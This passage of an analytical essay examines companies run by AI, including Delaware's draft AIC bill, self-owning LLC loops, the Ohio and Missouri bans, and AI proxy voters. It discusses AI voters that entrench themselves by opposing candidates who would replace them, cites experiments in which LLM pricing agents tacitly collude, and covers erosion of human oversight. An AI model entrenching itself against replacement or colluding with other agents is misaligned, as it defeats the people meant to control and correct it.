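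LoPucki sees more danger in the same doctrine than Bayern does. He calls a company an algorithmic entity if a program makes its decisions without human participation and no human can still modify the program. Bayern had argued that such companies add little danger, because a program can already do almost as much with one willing human partner. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous partner would refuse to do some things, and that the police can arrest a human partner.

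He also points out that a program can copy itself and its company. He imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, one would survive on average. The chance of at least one surviving would be about 65 per cent if the ten decisions were independent, and lower if governments followed one another's example.

LoPucki may overstate how hard it would be to deter such a company. He argues that nothing could deter it from its goals, but he distinguishes those goals from the particular means of achieving them. A program whose goal is profit would have reason to avoid conduct that brought heavy fines, if it could predict the fines.

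LoPucki thinks legislatures are unlikely to solve the problem, because governments compete to register companies. Registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that banned algorithmic entities would lose business, and their founders could register elsewhere. Existing companies could often move too. Of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, all but China and Japan let companies move their legal home both in and out by at least one method.

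The competition is real, but LoPucki's forecast goes further than his evidence. Delaware has kept its ban on looped votes while leading the market, and LoPucki himself reports that Britain and Switzerland prohibit circular ownership of their companies. A state that banned pairs run by software would probably lose little business, since few founders are likely to want one. Bayern wrote in 2015 that legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes to prevent memberless companies. That is true of any one legislature, but both men recognise that founders need only one state that still allows such companies.

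### Who can still intervene

Bayern stresses that a company run by software remains subject to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state. The state where the companies were formed has the most direct power, because an operating agreement cannot override the rules that let its officials dissolve them. Other states cannot dissolve the companies, but they can set conditions for doing business within their borders and seize assets there.

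Creditors can sue either company and collect from its assets. If nobody answers the lawsuit, the creditor can win by default. Bayern therefore suggests programming the company to hire a lawyer when someone sues it, or keeping one on retainer from the start.

A court can also dissolve an LLC at a member's request if running it under its operating agreement is no longer reasonably practicable. The obvious reason to ask would be that the program had stopped working properly or no longer suited the business. Bayern warns that an agreement can stop fitting its circumstances over time. But each company's only member is the other, so the request would have to come from a company run by the same faulty program. Judges also rarely grant such requests. If the program broke down completely, the companies might continue to exist legally until they missed a fee or a filing and the state dissolved them.

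Whoever runs the program may be able to act faster than any of these. LoPucki lists a computer and internet access among the things such a company needs. If the companies own their equipment and a copy of the program, an outsider would need legal authority to switch them off. If they rent computing power, the supplier can cut them off when the contract allows it or when they stop paying.

If the two companies rely on another firm's AI model, they depend on that firm even more. The firm could retrain, restrict or withdraw the model, subject only to its contract with them. Under LoPucki's definition, the companies would not be algorithmic entities, because people could still modify the program that directs them. People at the firm could change how both companies make decisions with one update, although they are not members of either company and never signed the operating agreements.

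## Laws that would admit or bar AI as a company's decision-maker

Bayern and LoPucki argued about statutes whose drafters had probably never considered that software might run a company. Lawmakers began to address that possibility in 2025 and 2026. Delaware officials and Argentina's government proposed new kinds of company for AI systems to run, while legislators in Ohio and Missouri proposed banning AI systems from management. None of the American bills has a rule for a company that owns itself through another company, so any of them might accidentally allow AI to run a closed ownership loop.

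### Delaware's AI company

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to plan a supervised trial of AI agents in corporate governance, after the state's legislature passed a resolution on the subject. An AI agent is software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would put the plan into law and create a legal form called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

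An AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would run the business and keep a record of its actions. The member would choose the agent, could change its training, and could dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. The member would control an ordinary AIC because they could replace the agent much as a sole shareholder can replace a board.

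The member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But only organisations could apply during the trial, so an individual would have to own an AIC through one.

The draft requires only limited human involvement. An applicant must name an individual as its contact with the officials. The member must also have a representative, an individual who can act on its behalf, and must give that person's details to the business that accepts legal papers for the AIC. Neither person has to own part of the AIC or approve what the AI agent does. The member chooses the representative, and the draft does not make the representative liable for the AIC's debts.

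### How an AIC could come to own itself

Under the draft, "An AIC may not be the member of an AIC." This rules out two AICs owning each other directly, the arrangement closest to Bayern's pair. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member of an AIC, and the draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning that LLC.

Suppose a founder sets up an LLC, which gets approval and forms an AIC. The founder then gives the LLC to the AIC. The two companies now own each other, and neither has a human owner. A transfer of an AIC takes effect only once its public certificate names the new member, but giving away the LLC would not change the certificate, because the LLC would still be the AIC's member.

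Most of the safeguards in the draft depend on the member and stop working in this loop. The AIC, as the LLC's only owner, could normally decide what the LLC does, and the AI agent decides for the AIC. The agent could therefore use the LLC's powers to approve changes to its own training, choose its successor or replace the human representative. The LLC would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the LLC could sue in the AIC's name to enforce them.

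The rules on capital would also weaken. An AIC must have more assets than debts, by a margin that the secretary of state sets, and must hold at least that margin in cash. If it falls short, its member has to add money, and creditors can enforce this. But the LLC, as the member, might own nothing except the AIC and so have no money to add. The AIC could also try to count its stake in the LLC as an asset, although the value of that stake would come from the AIC's own assets. The same double counting inflates the share values of two companies that own each other. The cash requirement would be harder to evade, since a stake in the LLC is not cash.

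An AIC may act only within its stated purpose and the plan that officials approved, so accepting the LLC as a gift might break the rules. Delaware could remove the doubt by barring an AIC from owning its member "directly or indirectly", a phrase already in the state's ban on looped votes for ordinary subsidiaries.

### The trial and the power to end it

A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide who could take part. Each applicant would have to explain the risks, submit a plan for testing the business and closing it early, and swear that it could switch off the AI agent. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. An agency that enforces a law could refuse an exemption from it.

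Each test would have to finish within 24 months. Before dealing with another party, the AIC would have to disclose that the state did not endorse it, when the test would end, and where to complain. The draft's definitions limited those parties to organisations, so an AIC could not sell to individual consumers.

Several people could shut an AIC down:

| Who | When they could act | Any appeal |
|---|---|---|
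| The member | At any time | None needed |
| The secretary of state | On reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the rules, a crime or harm to the state's residents, among other things | To the committee |
| The committee | On grounds that it sets in its own rules | None |
| The Court of Chancery, if a creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general applies | For cause, such as too little capital, unlawful activity or 30 days without an AI agent | Not specified |

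These powers go well beyond what outsiders have over a closed loop of ordinary Delaware corporations. A creditor of an AIC, for example, could act as soon as the company's capital fell below the minimum, without waiting for it to become insolvent. The court could also choose a remedy other than dissolution, perhaps ordering the AIC to sell the LLC to someone outside the loop.

During the trial, the secretary of state could end a loop run by AI but could not take over its management. Officials would first have to notice the loop, and they might not, because the draft does not explicitly require applicants to say who owns them and the founder could give the LLC away after winning approval. The public would be even less likely to find out, because the draft exempts the trial's records from the state's freedom of information law. The committee could solve this by making approval conditional on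 the member keeping a human owner.

The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, expects lawmakers to take it up in 2027. It would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents on safety assessments and the industry's role. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives.

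### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei's government has proposed replacing Argentina's 1972 companies law. The bill would add automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through shared software, usually on a blockchain. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee in June, as Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The bill would also reduce the state's say in how companies organise themselves, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026).

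Press accounts disagree about whether a human would have to supervise these companies. RedUSERS's *¿Empresas gobernadas por IA en Argentina?* (2026) reports that AI could make the decisions but a human would have to supervise. The headline of Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) describes companies without human supervision. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reports that the bill would give AI legal personality and quotes experts who fear a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

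Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, thinks the press has exaggerated the bill's effect, though he favours giving AI legal personality as a way to regulate it (Perfil, *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia*, 2026).

Even if the law required a supervisor, two companies that owned each other and were run by the same AI system could each appoint the other's supervisor and dismiss anyone who interfered. The requirement would constrain them only if the supervisor could overrule the system and the companies could not freely replace the supervisor. News reports in late September and early October 2026 still described the plan as a bill.

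### Bans on AI managers

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, from the 2025–26 session, would instead bar an AI system from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also bar AI systems from owning property or becoming legal persons.

Missouri legislators proposed almost the same wording. The Senate version is Senate Bill 859, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*. In the House, a committee combined House Bill 1769 with a similar bill and rewrote them as the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*. Both versions set an effective date of 28 August 2026. There is no sign that either version, or Ohio's bill, had become law by early December 2026.

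The bans would probably not reach a human director who does whatever an AI system recommends, because the company would have appointed a person and there would be no appointment to cancel. Someone could argue that the system "serves" in a similar role because it makes all the decisions, but the bills do not say what should then happen to the director or to the company's past decisions. Under the Ohio bill, however, a company must properly oversee any AI system it uses that could affect people's welfare or property, and inadequate supervision may count as negligence. A director who approved everything without looking could therefore cost the company money, but would remain a director.

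The bans are more likely to apply to Bayern's pair of LLCs, whose operating agreements leave every decision to a program, because a court could easily call that program a manager or something similar. But cancelling the program's role would not put anyone else in charge. If the management of each LLC then passed to its member, that member would be the other LLC, which would have lost its decision-maker too. American bans on looped votes have the same weakness in a fully closed loop, where they can leave a company with no voters.

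The property rules would not break a loop either. They stop an AI system from owning shares, but in a loop the shares belong to the companies, which remain legal persons under all these bills. Ohio's bill would also attribute assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". That would normally be the company using the system, which already owns the shares. But if another firm developed or operated the system, the wording might give that firm a claim to them. In a closed loop, such a claim would create an outside owner, though the drafters are very unlikely to have intended an AI developer to acquire its customers' investments.

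Missouri's Senate bill has a more useful provision for people harmed by a company in the loop. It would let courts hold "parent companies, controlling entities, or key stakeholders" liable if they directed an AI system while hiding behind layers of companies. A court could use this against a founder who still directed the program, even if the founder owned nothing. The Missouri House of Representatives' summary of *HB 1769* shows that the original House bill contained the same provision, but the committee's version leaves it out.

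All of these bans would also face the problem that Bayern and LoPucki identified, because the law of a company's home state normally decides who may manage it. The founder of a software-run pair could register both companies elsewhere and still do business in Ohio. Ohio could try to deny recognition to their AI managers, but its bill does not address companies from other states.

### The case for a legal form

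The best argument for the AIC is that companies run by AI may already be possible, but without any of its safeguards. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, point out that several states have no law that clearly prevents such companies. They expect a ban to fail. A recognised legal form would give people an identifiable company to sue, with money behind it and a record of what its AI agent did. Without that form, they warn, the business would move abroad or to anonymous networks that no court can reach.

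Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee, made a similar point about agents that already make deals. According to Spotlight Delaware, he told a meeting in June that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong.

An AIC would be much easier to supervise than Bayern's pair, but nobody would have to use one. The draft doesn't change existing LLC law, so a founder who wanted no minimum capital and no supervising committee could still try to set up the pair. The trial would attract the founders most willing to accept supervision, so its results might be weak evidence about the rest.

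It offers those founders protection from liability. An AIC's member would not ordinarily have to pay for the AI agent's mistakes if the company had enough capital at the time. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. TechSpot reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the protection too generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He also notes that another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubts whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection.

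This protection would matter less in a closed loop, which has no human owner to protect. Whoever instructed the AI agent might benefit from the business without being a member of it. The draft does not shield such a person, but a victim would first have to identify them.

The plan's supporters also have interests of their own. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Nay's firm is building the system and that Patibanda-Sanchez would help to run it. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company could bring the state a lot of revenue, and company taxes and fees already supply about a third of Delaware's budget. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki expected to defeat regulation. So far, though, it has produced a much stricter proposal than he feared, with capital requirements, a committee and an expiry date.

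### Who pays when many companies share one model

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, treats personhood for AI entities as a problem of incentives. He argues that AI companies are so cheap to create that their owners can divide a business among many of them, each with little capital. Legal Theory Blog reproduces the abstract of his paper in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

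Suppose a business runs 100 delivery robots, and each can do $1 million of damage if it malfunctions. If one company with $5 million in capital owns them all, it can pay a victim in full. If each robot belongs to a separate company with $50,000, the total capital is the same, but the victim can collect only $50,000. Delaware's draft sets the minimum capital separately for each AIC, so it could have this problem unless the committee limits how many AICs one owner can control.

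Zucca's other concern is that many companies may use the same AI model, so one defect could make them all fail at once. If all 100 robots malfunction, the damage is $100 million, and $5 million covers only a twentieth of that, however the owner has divided the money. Capital rules like those for insurers, which require enough capital to cover all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes, might not help. If the shared failure is rarer than that, companies get almost no reward for preventing it.

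Zucca thinks current liability rules leave developers with only a small fraction of the cost of the harm their models cause. He wants courts to add up the liability of companies under common control, and to make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models. The Ohio and Missouri bills would let victims sue developers over defects under ordinary product liability principles. Delaware's draft has no rule for developers.

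His proposal on common control would be hard to apply to a closed loop if courts looked only at shareholdings, because the companies have no shareholders outside the loop. A court would instead have to ask who chose or instructed the AI system. Making developers liable avoids that difficulty, because a victim would not need to trace who owns the companies. The developer would also usually be a firm with its own money and human shareholders.

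### Requiring a human in control

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre oppose all machine-only companies. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish natural persons, who have rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have rights because this is useful. They count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, but argue that Delaware's AIC would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation.

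They fear that giving AI systems almost any right would lead to more rights, until humans lost power to AI. Their recommendations include requiring natural persons to control AI systems, registering those systems, and making their decisions readable to humans in court, so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability.

The history they recount gives some reason to doubt that one right must lead to another. They trace the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV, who in about 1250 explained how a monastery could have rights without having a soul. Companies have held property and made contracts for centuries without acquiring most of the rights of human beings. Still, monasteries and companies have always acted through people, who could be arrested or persuaded to change their minds. The Delaware trial may also be meant to lead further, since Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the state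 wants to move the AIC into its permanent law if the trial goes well.

Of these proposals, only a requirement for human control directly targets a loop that no human runs. Its effect would depend on what counts as control. If a human director were enough, a company could appoint someone who signed whatever the AI system produced. Requiring that the human be able to overrule and replace the system would rule out Bayern's pair in its pure form and the AIC that owns itself through an LLC.

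Even the stricter rule would not make that human answerable to anyone. In the earlier example of A and B, the three directors who could gain control of both companies are natural persons, and no outside shareholder can dismiss them. If they used an AI system that they could switch off at any time, they would satisfy a requirement for human control. To make them accountable as well, the law would have to give someone outside the ownership loop the power to remove them.

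## A closed loop whose shares are voted by AI systems

The bills in Ohio and Missouri would stop companies from making an AI system a director or manager. They would probably not stop a company from letting an AI system decide how to vote the company's shares in other companies. In an ownership loop, those votes choose the boards, so AI systems could choose every director even if all the directors were human, as Delaware requires.

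### AI systems that already take part in votes

Samruk-Kazyna is a state holding company that controls many of Kazakhstan's largest businesses. It has assets of $96 billion, according to Smolina's *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (2026). In September 2025 an AI system called SKAI joined the company's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, built on a Kazakh language model and able to analyse the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of the year, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

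*Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. The board's powers include pricing the fund's shares and buying or selling stakes of 10 per cent or more in other companies (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). But SKAI has only one of the board's eight votes, and the government, the fund's only shareholder, elects the board (Samruk-Kazyna, *Board of Directors*). The seven human members can outvote SKAI if enough of them agree.

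It is also unclear whether the vote is valid. Ospanov points out that Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors and forbids them to delegate their work. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so a person has to sign it, and the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* presents SKAI mainly as a source of analysis and sets a target of taking up to 70 per cent of decisions "with AI support" within two years.

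JPMorgan's asset management business has replaced outside voting advisers with an AI platform called Proxy IQ, according to *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026). But the platform produces recommendations for human portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International.

### Eleven AI voters at each meeting

In Iwai's example, twelve companies each own 5 per cent of every other. Suppose that each has a human board, which lets an AI system decide how to vote the company's shares in the others. At company A's annual meeting, the systems of the other eleven companies cast 55 per cent of the votes, and A's own system casts none.

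In a fully closed version, each company owns one eleventh of every other, or about 9.1 per cent, and there are no outside shareholders. These stakes are too small to trigger the Korean or Delaware limits on voting, though a judge who followed Allen might still disallow the votes. We assume here that all the companies can vote.

A challenger now stands against A's board, and each AI voter turns against the incumbents with a probability of 10 per cent. In the majority-closed loop, suppose that all the outsiders support the challenger with their 45 per cent. The challenger then needs two of the AI voters, because one would only tie the vote. When the eleven systems decide independently, the probability that at least two turn is

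1 − 0.9¹¹ − 11 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.30.

The probability that at least two systems side with the challenger is one minus the combined chance that none or exactly one does. In the fully closed loop, the challenger needs six of the eleven systems, and the probability falls to about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400.

If all the companies run the same model and it always votes the same way for all of them, the eleven voters act as one. The board then has a 10 per cent chance of losing in either loop. Sharing a model therefore makes the board less likely to lose in the majority-closed loop, but more than 300 times as likely to lose in the fully closed loop.

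The table also shows what happens if the twelve companies divide equally between two or three models that decide independently of each other.

| Models in use | A's board loses, majority-closed loop | A's board loses, fully closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve | 30% | 0.03% |
| Three | 27% | 2.8% |
| Two | 19% | 10% |
| One | 10% | 10% |

When the companies in a fully closed loop use two AI models between them, the loop behaves like two companies that own all of each other. Five of the voters at A's meeting run the same model as A and six run the other, so the other model has enough votes to decide alone. The same happens at every company, so each model chooses the boards of the companies that run the other.

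Whether a shared model makes A's board safer than independent voters do depends on how many AI voters must defect for a challenger to win. If only half of the outside shares are voted, all for the challenger, four must defect. With independent systems, the probability of that is 1.9 per cent, so a shared model would make the board less safe, even in the majority-closed loop. If two thirds of the outside shares are voted, the challenger needs three defectors, and the two risks are about equal. A shared model helps the incumbents only when the outside shareholders are united against them and likely to vote.

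Copies of a model may also disagree, because their instructions differ or because the model's answers vary between runs. If the copies vote as one at half of the contested meetings and independently at the rest, the probabilities are about 20 per cent in the majority-closed loop and 5 per cent in the fully closed one. The fully closed loop's boards are then still about 170 times as vulnerable as they would be with independent voters.

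Boards may also lose their votes at the same time. If each of the twelve boards in the fully closed loop faced a challenger every year, independent voters would remove one board about every 280 years. A shared model that judged every board the same way would remove all twelve at once, about once a decade.

### Experiments with AI agents for different firms

Whether AI voters would act alike is partly an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from pricing experiments. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices for four competing firms. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Each agent had to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. It saw all four firms' prices from the past 20 rounds but could not communicate with the other agents.

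If all four firms charged the monopoly price, each would earn 0.20 per round, compared with 0.08 under ordinary competition. But each had an incentive to undercut the others, because a firm that cut its price from about 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would earn 0.34. Each of the others would then earn only 0.08.

Lee tested eleven combinations of models and ran each 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made. Four firms using Gemini captured 72 per cent, and four using DeepSeek captured 24 per cent. Four firms using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

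Mixing the models did not by itself make the firms compete harder. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average market with only one. But two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep any market from settling. This suggests that a few unpredictable voters in the loop could unsettle boards that the other systems would have left alone.

Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which two firms run by AI models decided how much to produce. Pairs running the same model did not collude more than pairs whose models came from different developers. Telling the models not to collude had little effect, but outside enforcement reduced collusion. If voting systems behaved the same way, telling them not to protect each other's boards might achieve little unless someone checked the votes.

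There is limited evidence that models favour their own kind. In Lee's summary of a study by Papachristou and Yuan (2025), language models forming networks preferred links to models like themselves. However, similar models need not be copies, and choosing a contact is very different from choosing a board.

Agents with a shared goal do not always coordinate well either. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models on 100 maps, with five trials on each. Teams of agents had to divide up goals, and when agents chose the same goal, they had to settle the conflict without discussion. On average, the teams using language models to do this finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner than teams using a fixed rule, but success depended strongly on the model. Teams running either of two Llama models did worse than a simple method with no language model.

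It may not matter why agents coordinate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which varied the firms' agents in five ways, leaves open whether they reason their way to high prices or repeat patterns from their training data, and argues that their behaviour matters more for policy. The same holds for a loop, where A's directors keep their seats whether the other systems have reasoned that mutual support is advantageous or simply vote for incumbents out of habit.

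Keeping a board in office should be easier than keeping prices high. A firm that cuts its price gains at once, but in the fully closed loop a system that votes against a board achieves nothing unless five others do the same. Lee cites a field study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. These results make it plausible that AI voters would keep each other's boards in office without any agreement between the companies. They are less informative about whether six systems could coordinate to remove a board.

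### Who controls an AI voter

In the example, a vote against the incumbents happens by chance, with a probability of 10 per cent. In practice, people could make such a vote far more or less likely. The table compares the people who have power over SKAI with those who would have power over the loop's AI voters.

| | SKAI | An AI voter in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the system | Kazakhstan's government | The company's board |
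| Writes its instructions | Human operators | The board, its staff or a software supplier |
| Can replace it | The government | The company's board |
| Supplies the computing | Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies | Probably the developer or a cloud provider |
| Answers for it in law | Unsettled, though SKAI itself cannot | Mainly the directors who rely on it |

Nearly all the lines of control over SKAI lead back to the state. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's tasks and that outsiders would never learn how they had worded them. In the loop, A's board chooses the system that votes on who sits on the other eleven boards, but it has no say over the eleven systems that vote on its own members. Replacing its system would therefore change one vote at every other company but none at A.

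Directors who want to keep their seats therefore need the AI systems at six other companies to vote for them. The boards could arrange this by agreeing on a common instruction for their systems, such as voting for incumbent directors unless they have broken the law. This would work much like the blank proxies of the Japanese groups, where companies let each other's managers fill in the votes. The directors would together control the companies, even though the AI systems would cast the votes.

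A software supplier could have as much influence as the boards if it wrote the standard instructions for all twelve, since small differences in wording can matter. Lee reports that in an experiment by Fish and colleagues (2024), seemingly innocuous changes to the instructions affected how high AI agents kept prices. Common instructions could also make different models vote alike, so a loop that used twelve models might have fewer than twelve independent voters.

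The developer of a shared model can change all the votes with one update, without owning a share. It would risk losing its customers if they noticed, since each board can switch to another model. The supplier of the computing can stop the systems from voting but cannot choose how they vote. Because of the holdover rule, stopping them helps whoever is in office.

Legal responsibility is the weakest of these forms of control. The law treats the AI system as a tool, so the directors are responsible for using it carelessly. But they owe their duties mainly to their own company, and in the fully closed loop its only shareholders are the other companies in the loop. The boards that could sue A's directors depend partly on A's votes for their own seats. Creditors and the state could still act, within the limits that apply to any closed loop.

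### When nobody checks the votes

If A's directors decide how to vote and the AI system only fills in the forms, the directors are in control and the system doesn't affect who wins. If they give it a general aim and never check the results, they have given up part of their power. The outcome then depends on how the system applies that aim, which the directors may have forgotten, to candidates they had never heard of when they set it.

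Most real arrangements would probably fall between these, with a person approving each recommendation. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, welcomed AI voting recommendations in a speech published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), but said that someone had to review them. He also said that many fund managers already use an outside adviser's recommendations as their default, and that overriding any default takes a lot of effort. If a director approves every recommendation, the voting record doesn't show whether the director agreed with them all or read none of them.

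The system's explanations of its votes would not be conclusive. Lee cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showing that a model's stated reasons need not reflect the computation behind its answer. A board would learn more by giving the system two ballots that differ in one detail and comparing the votes.

A useful test would vary whether a candidate plans to replace the AI system. Suppose that the systems tend to vote against candidates who do. An instruction to favour continuity might be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it. In the fully closed loop, such systems at seven companies could then decide every election, and so choose the directors who decide whether to keep the systems. At a meeting of one of the seven, the other six have a majority of the eleven votes, and at any of the remaining five companies all seven can vote.

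This is the version of the loop in which software is most plausibly in control. The directors would still have the advantage of speed, because a board can cancel a software contract in a day, while a shareholder vote on the board usually requires a meeting with notice. In Delaware, though, shareholders can usually act by written consent without waiting for a meeting.

If all twelve companies had started with such systems and only one board switched, the other eleven could still vote out its directors and have their successors restore the old software. Seven boards would have to switch before the remaining systems lost their majority at every company. In the majority-closed loop, the outsiders cannot elect a board by themselves, but if they all supported the boards that switched, two such boards would be enough, because the ten remaining systems could only tie the vote at 50 per cent.

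### Companies that no longer need people

More broadly, companies run by AI might stop serving people at all. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. All three have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so these people can bargain or refuse to cooperate.

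If AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely on people a little less. No single step looks like a transfer of power, and a company that holds back is at a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses of human influence reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on people can use their money to influence the laws that protect people.

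The Japanese groups offer some support for the idea that companies neglect people whose approval they do not need. Their managers were safe from shareholders and often paid them low dividends. But the managers still needed their employees, whose jobs were relatively secure. The Japanese case therefore does not show what happens when companies stop needing employees too, which is the most important step in the argument.

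One reply is that owners do not have to be useful. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but can still vote for directors who will pay a dividend. If AI makes the company more profitable, its shareholders can become richer while its workers lose bargaining power. Share ownership protects people only in proportion to what they own, so someone with no savings would need the government to tax the profits and share them out.

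People can also use AI to defend their interests. Daly imagined an AI agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting papers and compares them with an investor's stated values at almost no cost. That could help small shareholders, who seldom find it worth the trouble to vote. Automation can also favour incumbents. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes American schemes that let individual investors give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends.

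Governments can still tax, regulate and dissolve companies, even ones that don't need people. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a state which collects its taxes from AI-run businesses also depends less on its citizens. That is a reason to expect the state to protect them less, but it does not show that voters would lose the power to remove a government before they noticed.

In a fully closed loop, people would lose the protection that comes from ownership. Nobody outside the loop could vote for a dividend, with or without an AI adviser, and the companies' profits would belong to no person. Until now, much of the money leaving such a loop would have gone to people as wages. If AI systems took over the work, wages would shrink, and the companies would pay more of their money to suppliers of computing and electricity, or keep it.

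The loop would still need outside customers, and it would owe taxes. Its twelve companies could trade with each other, but unless they could produce everything they used, they would have to sell something to the rest of the world. Customers could refuse to buy from the loop, but they would have no more say in who ran it than the customers of any other business.

The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear does not require a loop, either. A company with a million human shareholders could drift the same way if most of them let software vote for the incumbents and never reviewed that choice. But those shareholders could change their minds. In a majority-closed loop, outsiders who changed their minds would also need the help of two AI voters, and a fully closed loop would have no outside shareholders.

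### How human incumbents differ

Human incumbents eventually retire or die, and their successors may want something else. An AI voter does not age, but developers replace old models with new ones that may judge the same candidates differently. If all twelve companies use the same model, every board in the loop faces that change at the same time.

People also quarrel, and the Health-Chem circle came before a judge only because Speiser and Baker did. Copies of one model with the same instructions would have less to quarrel about and no personal fortunes at stake. Systems with different instructions could well disagree, but their dispute might never reach a court unless a person sued.

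The law can pressure a human manager directly. A Korean court ordered Korea Zinc's chief executive to pay damages for refusing to count Young Poong's votes. In November 2026, Kazakhstan's authorities detained Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and the fund had a new chief executive on 1 December, as Smolina reports. Zhakupov had sat on the same board as SKAI. A court cannot fine or detain an AI system, so it has to find the people who instructed the system or failed to supervise it.

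Managers want to be paid, which costs the company money but gives outsiders something to offer, such as the post Agee got at Allied. An AI voter has no use for a job or a payment, but a challenger could try to persuade it by wording the candidates' statements in whatever way the model responds to best. If the eleven voters used different models, the challenger would need wording that worked on at least six of them to win in the fully closed loop. If they all used the same model, wording that worked on it could win all eleven votes.
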